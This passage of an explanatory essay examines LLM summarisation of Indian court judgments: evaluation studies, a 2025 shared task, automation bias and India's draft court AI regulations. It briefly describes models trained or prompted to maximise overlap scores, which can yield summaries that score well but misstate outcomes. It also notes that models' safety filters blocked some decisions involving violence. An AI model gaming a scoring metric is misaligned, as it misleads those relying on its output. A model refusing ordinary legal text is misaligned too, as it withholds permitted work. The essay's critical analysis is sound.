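It makes sense that giving the model the whole document would improve accuracy. In a case like the contempt appeal from the 2023 study, the model would receive the finding of guilt and its reversal together.

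But the 16k ChatGPT's summaries were also much shorter. Dividing ROUGE-2 recall by precision gives a length of about 55% of the headnote for the 16k version and 89% for the small-chunk version, or very roughly 510 and 830 words. A shorter summary has room for less information and fewer mistakes. The students' scores would probably have moved in the same directions if the team had asked the small-chunk version for shorter summaries.

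The other collections have the same limitation. On the UK judgments, the 16k ChatGPT again had the highest factuality, 4.06, and the lowest informativeness, 3.01. On the government reports, GPT-4 Turbo, which processed each report whole, had the highest factuality of the five, 3.89, and the lowest informativeness, 2.94. Its summaries also tended to be short. To separate the effects of chunking and length, the team would have had to compare summaries of equal length from one model, with and without chunking.

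### Why copied sentences lost marks

CaseSummarizer's automatic scores were 1.0 on all three consistency measures, but the students rated its factuality 3.64 out of 5. On the UK judgments, its factuality score of 3.62 was the lowest of the five.

Copied sentences can mislead out of context. Deroy and colleagues cite earlier research that sorted such faults into five types, including pronouns that point to the wrong person and passages that lose part of their argument. As an example of the first type, suppose the invented Ram Lal judgment says "The trial court ruled for Ram Lal", and the program copies that sentence and then skips to "It ordered him to pay the State of Bihar Rs 500 in costs." A reader would think that the trial court had ordered the winner to pay. Copying the dealer's tax argument without the court's rejection of it would be an example of the second type.

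The students may also have let readability influence their marks. On the Indian judgments, the five summarizers rank in the same order for factuality as for coherence, and on the UK judgments only two adjacent summarizers swap places. Context could also explain this, since a summary that jumps between distant sentences is both harder to follow and easier to misread. But if fluent summaries seemed more accurate than they were, some of the 16k ChatGPT's lead would come from its style.

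## The case for human checking, newer models and Indian courts

Deroy and colleagues ended both studies with the same advice: lawyers should not rely on the models unsupervised, and a legal expert should monitor the summaries. The usual name for this arrangement, in which a person checks a machine's output before anyone uses it, is human-in-the-loop. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. The models make errors in their summaries.
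2. Automatic checks miss some of those errors.
3. A legal expert would catch them.

The studies contain plenty of evidence that the models made errors and that the scores missed some, but almost none about how well an expert finds them. Neither study gave a lawyer summaries with known errors to see how many the lawyer would find.

ChatGPT presented four lawyers as the convicted appellants. Name matching can't detect this mistake, which is a good reason to have a person check the summaries. But the sentence reads well, so a reviewer would probably have to check it against the judgment to notice the error. The law students who rated summaries in the 2024 study agreed less about factuality than about any other quality, so a single reader might miss some errors.

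Deroy and colleagues also limited their advice to the models of the time, so better models could make it obsolete.

### Ghosh's later work

Saptarshi Ghosh later co-edited a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* about LLMs with Kripabandhu Ghosh and others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Law Journal*, Ghosh (2025) told fellow researchers in November that the issue had drawn 55 submissions, a record for the journal's special issues, and that the editors had accepted 15. According to the issue's description, *Applications and Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, legal practitioners are starting to rely on LLMs despite cautions from the US federal judiciary.

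A month later, Datta, Paul and colleagues (2025) were more direct about checking in *Findings of the JUST-NLP 2025 Shared Task*, a paper on a competition that Ghosh helped to organize and on which he is the last of eleven authors. They call expert review "essential" for assessing whether summaries are correct and complete. Their point is about evaluating summarizers in research, so it is narrower than the earlier advice, which was about summaries that people are going to use.

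The competition had a new collection of 1,800 Indian judgments with expert-written summaries: 1,200 for training, 200 for tuning and 400 for the final test. The test judgments average 7,920 words and their summaries 621, so a summarizer has to cut the text to about a thirteenth of its length, compared with a fifth for IN-Abs. Nine teams took part. The organizers ranked them by the average of ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU, all on a scale from 0 to 100. These are five of the results, from the workshop's proceedings, *The 1st Workshop on NLP for Empowering Justice* (2025):

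| Rank | Team | Method | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FourCorners | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned and then rewarded for high scores | 34.91 | 33.34 | 21.49 | 29.91 |
| 2 | Juris-Summ | LED, with overlapping chunks for long judgments | 29.62 | 28.56 | 21.67 | 26.62 |
| 3 | TLDR-Uniandes | GPT-4.1 with elaborate prompts | 26.88 | 27.38 | 19.49 | 24.58 |
| 7 | BLANCKED | Extracted passages, rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.05 | 24.35 | 15.12 | 20.17 |
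| 9 | BDS-Lab | LegPegasus, one section of the judgment at a time | 16.51 | 22.41 | 5.08 | 14.67 |

The winning model had about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and beat systems built on much larger commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The FourCorners team first fine-tuned it on judgments and their summaries, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The program scored the summaries with BLEU and ROUGE, the same measures that decided the ranking.

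TLDR-Uniandes did something similar using only prompts. Its best prompt promised GPT-4.1 rewards for long exact matches and for phrases such as "held that" and "dismissed the appeal". That is a sensible way to win this competition, but a summary can contain all the right phrases and still misstate the outcome of the case.

No official score compared a summary with the court judgment it summarized. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe abstractive summaries as highly susceptible to factual inconsistencies. They also suggest that retrieval, picking out relevant passages before summarizing, improves factual grounding, but the rankings can't support that because they don't measure grounding. The competition therefore shows that teams got better at imitating expert summaries with the right training, but not whether their summaries contained less invented material.

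The organizers didn't have experts rate the summaries either, because legal experts were too expensive and too hard to get. Nine teams each summarized 400 test judgments, so reading all 3,600 summaries was unrealistic, but expert ratings of a random sample of 50 would have been useful. If a research group at a leading institute can't afford expert review of a sample, a busy court may struggle to review every summary.

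### What newer models change

*ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations and scores below those of GPT-3.5 on Indian legal tasks, including summarization of the IN-Abs judgments. Kripabandhu Ghosh is again a co-author. Although the paper is recent, its model, Llama 2 7B, dates from 2023 and is a tenth of the size of the Llama 2 model in the 2024 study. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries for coherence and overlap with the headnote. The reward did not take the judgment into account, so the training did little directly to discourage invented content. The result is a warning about using that method on a small, old model and has little bearing on what the models of 2026 can do.

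*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) is more relevant. M. Mikail Demir and M. Abdullah Canbaz gave seven recent LLMs the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The strongest models were correct up to 97% of the time.

The test had 3,396 claims about 85 decisions. An LLM wrote 849 true claims, using examples from real lawyers' briefs as a guide, and then produced false versions of them in seven ways. Several resemble the errors that Deroy and colleagues found:

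- It replaced a name with another name from the same decision, much as ChatGPT replaced the appellants with their lawyers.
- It reversed the outcome, for example from "affirmed" to "reversed".
- It attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the other way round.
- It added a plausible detail that the decision doesn't contain, such as a filing date or the length of a sentence.

This weakens the claim that automatic checks miss the serious errors. A model that reads the whole judgment has a good chance of detecting swapped names, which NEPrec misses. Still, the models sometimes accepted claims that the decision didn't support. They were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction, and they did worst with invented citations, which are claims that mention a real-sounding precedent absent from the decision.

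Old-fashioned name matching is well suited to that last kind of error because it looks for precedents that the decision never mentions. A court could run both checks at very little cost.

The effect on the claim that models make errors is less clear, because Demir and Canbaz tested whether models can check statements rather than write summaries. A model that can tell a correct account of a ruling from a distorted one probably understands judgments much better than ChatGPT did in 2023, and it would be surprising if its summaries weren't more accurate too. But the study doesn't give an error rate for summaries, and it used American decisions. It also left out decisions that triggered the models' safety filters, such as those that described homicide or sexual violence in detail, where a mistake in a summary could be especially harmful.

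So it would be wrong to assume that a 2026 model makes mistakes in almost every summary, as Deroy and colleagues found with the older models, and premature to assume that it makes none. Measuring how often current models make mistakes would require checking a random sample of their summaries, a step the 2023 study lacked.

### Would a reviewer catch the errors?

Fewer errors could make the reviewer's job harder, because someone who has read fifty good summaries in a row may start to skim. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias. *When Algorithms Meet the Bench*, an essay from DAKSH, an Indian organization that studies the courts, argues that this bias is especially worrying with LLMs because the prose they produce can easily end up in research notes and draft opinions. In November 2026, India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, similarly warned that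 a fluent and convincing answer to a legal research question isn't necessarily accurate (Hindustan Times, *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant*, 2026).

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) offers some evidence about fluency. Hemrajani asked 50 advanced law students to rate work by five LLMs, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, and by a lawyer with one year's experience. The students were not told that any of the work came from a person. One task was a one-page summary of a consumer dispute over insects in a hotel's juice, based on the complaint and the hotel's reply. The students rated Claude 3's summary highest and the lawyer's lowest. When asked to guess who had written each summary, 61% thought a person had written Claude 3's, and only 27% thought so of the lawyer's.

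The students did notice, however, that Llama 2 had invented a piece of evidence, a complaint registered on the hotel's website, and one complained that Claude 3 had missed nuances. Hemrajani was measuring the students' opinions of the work, so there is no count of the errors they overlooked. The summaries were of the two sides' filings, which are shorter and simpler than most Supreme Court judgments.

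The idea that reviewers trust fluent text too much is plausible, but neither Hemrajani nor Deroy and colleagues tested it directly, and DAKSH's warning is not based on an experiment. A proper test would give lawyers summaries with a known number of errors and record how many they found and how long they took. It should also include some summaries with no errors, to measure how often lawyers object to correct text.

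The other problem with human checking is the time it takes. The average judgment in the IN-Abs test set has 4,783 words, and its headnote has 932. A reviewer who reads both has 5,715 words to read, about a fifth more than someone who reads only the judgment. A lawyer working alone would therefore save no reading by using a summary and checking it in full.

The calculation changes when several people use the same summary. Suppose one reviewer reads everything and *n* other people then read only the summary. This takes less reading than if all *n* people read the judgment when:

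> 5,715 + 932n < 4,783n

That is true for two or more readers. Checking is slower than ordinary reading. If it takes three times as long per word, the summary needs five readers to save time overall, which is still very few for a published headnote. This assumes that those readers need only the summary, but a lawyer who decides to cite the case will have to read the judgment anyway. A full expert check therefore makes sense for law reports and court websites, but much less for a summary that one judge will read once.

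For those private summaries, the reviewer could check only the sentences that a program has flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 statements in a batch of summaries are wrong, and that a checking model classifies both true and false statements correctly 97% of the time. It would flag about 19 of the 20 errors, along with about 29 correct statements, and would probably miss at most one error. A lawyer would then look up about 49 statements instead of 1,000. Real results could well be worse, since 97% was the best result on claims written for a test.

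Flagging sentences can't reveal what a summary leaves out, and better models won't fix that by themselves. A summary can omit a crucial exception without containing anything false. This is a practical concern because, in the 2024 study, the summarizer that the students rated most accurate on the Indian judgments was also the one they rated least informative. A reviewer could reduce the risk by always reading the end of the judgment, where the court usually sets out its orders. In the contempt case, the end alone would have shown the reviewer that the Supreme Court had set aside the finding of guilt.

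### The draft rules for Indian courts

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* and invited comments by 20 June, later extending the deadline to 15 July. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases there, urged caution in its response, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. If they are finalised, each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect in that court and the courts below it.

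The draft has much in common with Deroy and colleagues' advice, but it doesn't mention their studies, and the resemblance doesn't show that they influenced it. Its definition of human-in-the-loop includes mandatory human review and verification, with a person making the final decision. Its definition of hallucination covers plausible output that is fabricated, incorrect, misleading or unsupported by the source material, so ChatGPT's sentence about the four lawyers would count even though all the names in it are real.

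That definition also includes made-up precedents. In July 2026 a court set aside tribunal orders that had relied on such precedents. Anyone can expose a made-up precedent by searching for it in a law database, but that search won't catch an unfaithful summary of a real judgment, because the case exists.

Regulation 19 lists document summarization among the permitted uses of AI. A court would need written approval in advance, and nominated officers would have to supervise and verify the work. The wording doesn't require these officers to be legal experts. The draft also requires an officer to certify the accuracy of transcripts and a person to verify that translations are faithful to the original. It sets no extra condition for summaries, although a bad summary can mislead a judge as badly as a bad translation.

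Regulation 8 contains the main rule on checking. Court staff and judges would have to treat AI output as advisory and take "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy before using it. The draft doesn't define reasonable care, so it is unclear whether an officer would have to compare a summary with the whole judgment or could stop at the flagged sentences. There are also two exceptions:

- The officer responsible for using the tool may skip verification after recording the reasons in writing. The draft doesn't limit what those reasons can be, so a heavy workload might do.
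- Tools used only for administrative work don't need case-by-case checks once the court's AI Secretariat has certified them as reliable. This shouldn't cover a summary that a judge uses to decide an appeal.

An officer who skipped the check would still take a risk, because under the same regulation officers alone are accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI, and they can't use a hallucination as an excuse for a palpably wrong one. Regulation 20 also forbids courts to base any judgment or finding solely on AI-generated information, and no authority can relax that ban. A judge who decided an appeal from an AI summary alone would seem to break it.

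Lawyers would likewise have to disclose their use of AI in any document they submit, and would be fully responsible if the AI-generated content turned out to be false or misleading. Courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with document analysis in a way that may affect the proceedings.

Making people responsible for checking doesn't give them more time to do it. Indian courts have more than 44 million pending cases, according to the proceedings of the 2025 workshop, and the draft leans towards using AI to reduce delays. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that refuses to permit a tool would have to give written reasons. The Chief Justice thinks a ban would only drive AI use underground, Hindustan Times reported. That is a fair argument against a ban, but it also makes the quality of the checks very important.

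The draft does offer a way to find out how good human checkers are. Under regulation 36, courts could try out a tool before adopting it, without using its output in real cases. During a trial, they could give officers summaries with planted errors and see how many the officers catch. But the draft criteria for these trials include the tool's accuracy and reliability, not the performance of the people who check its output.
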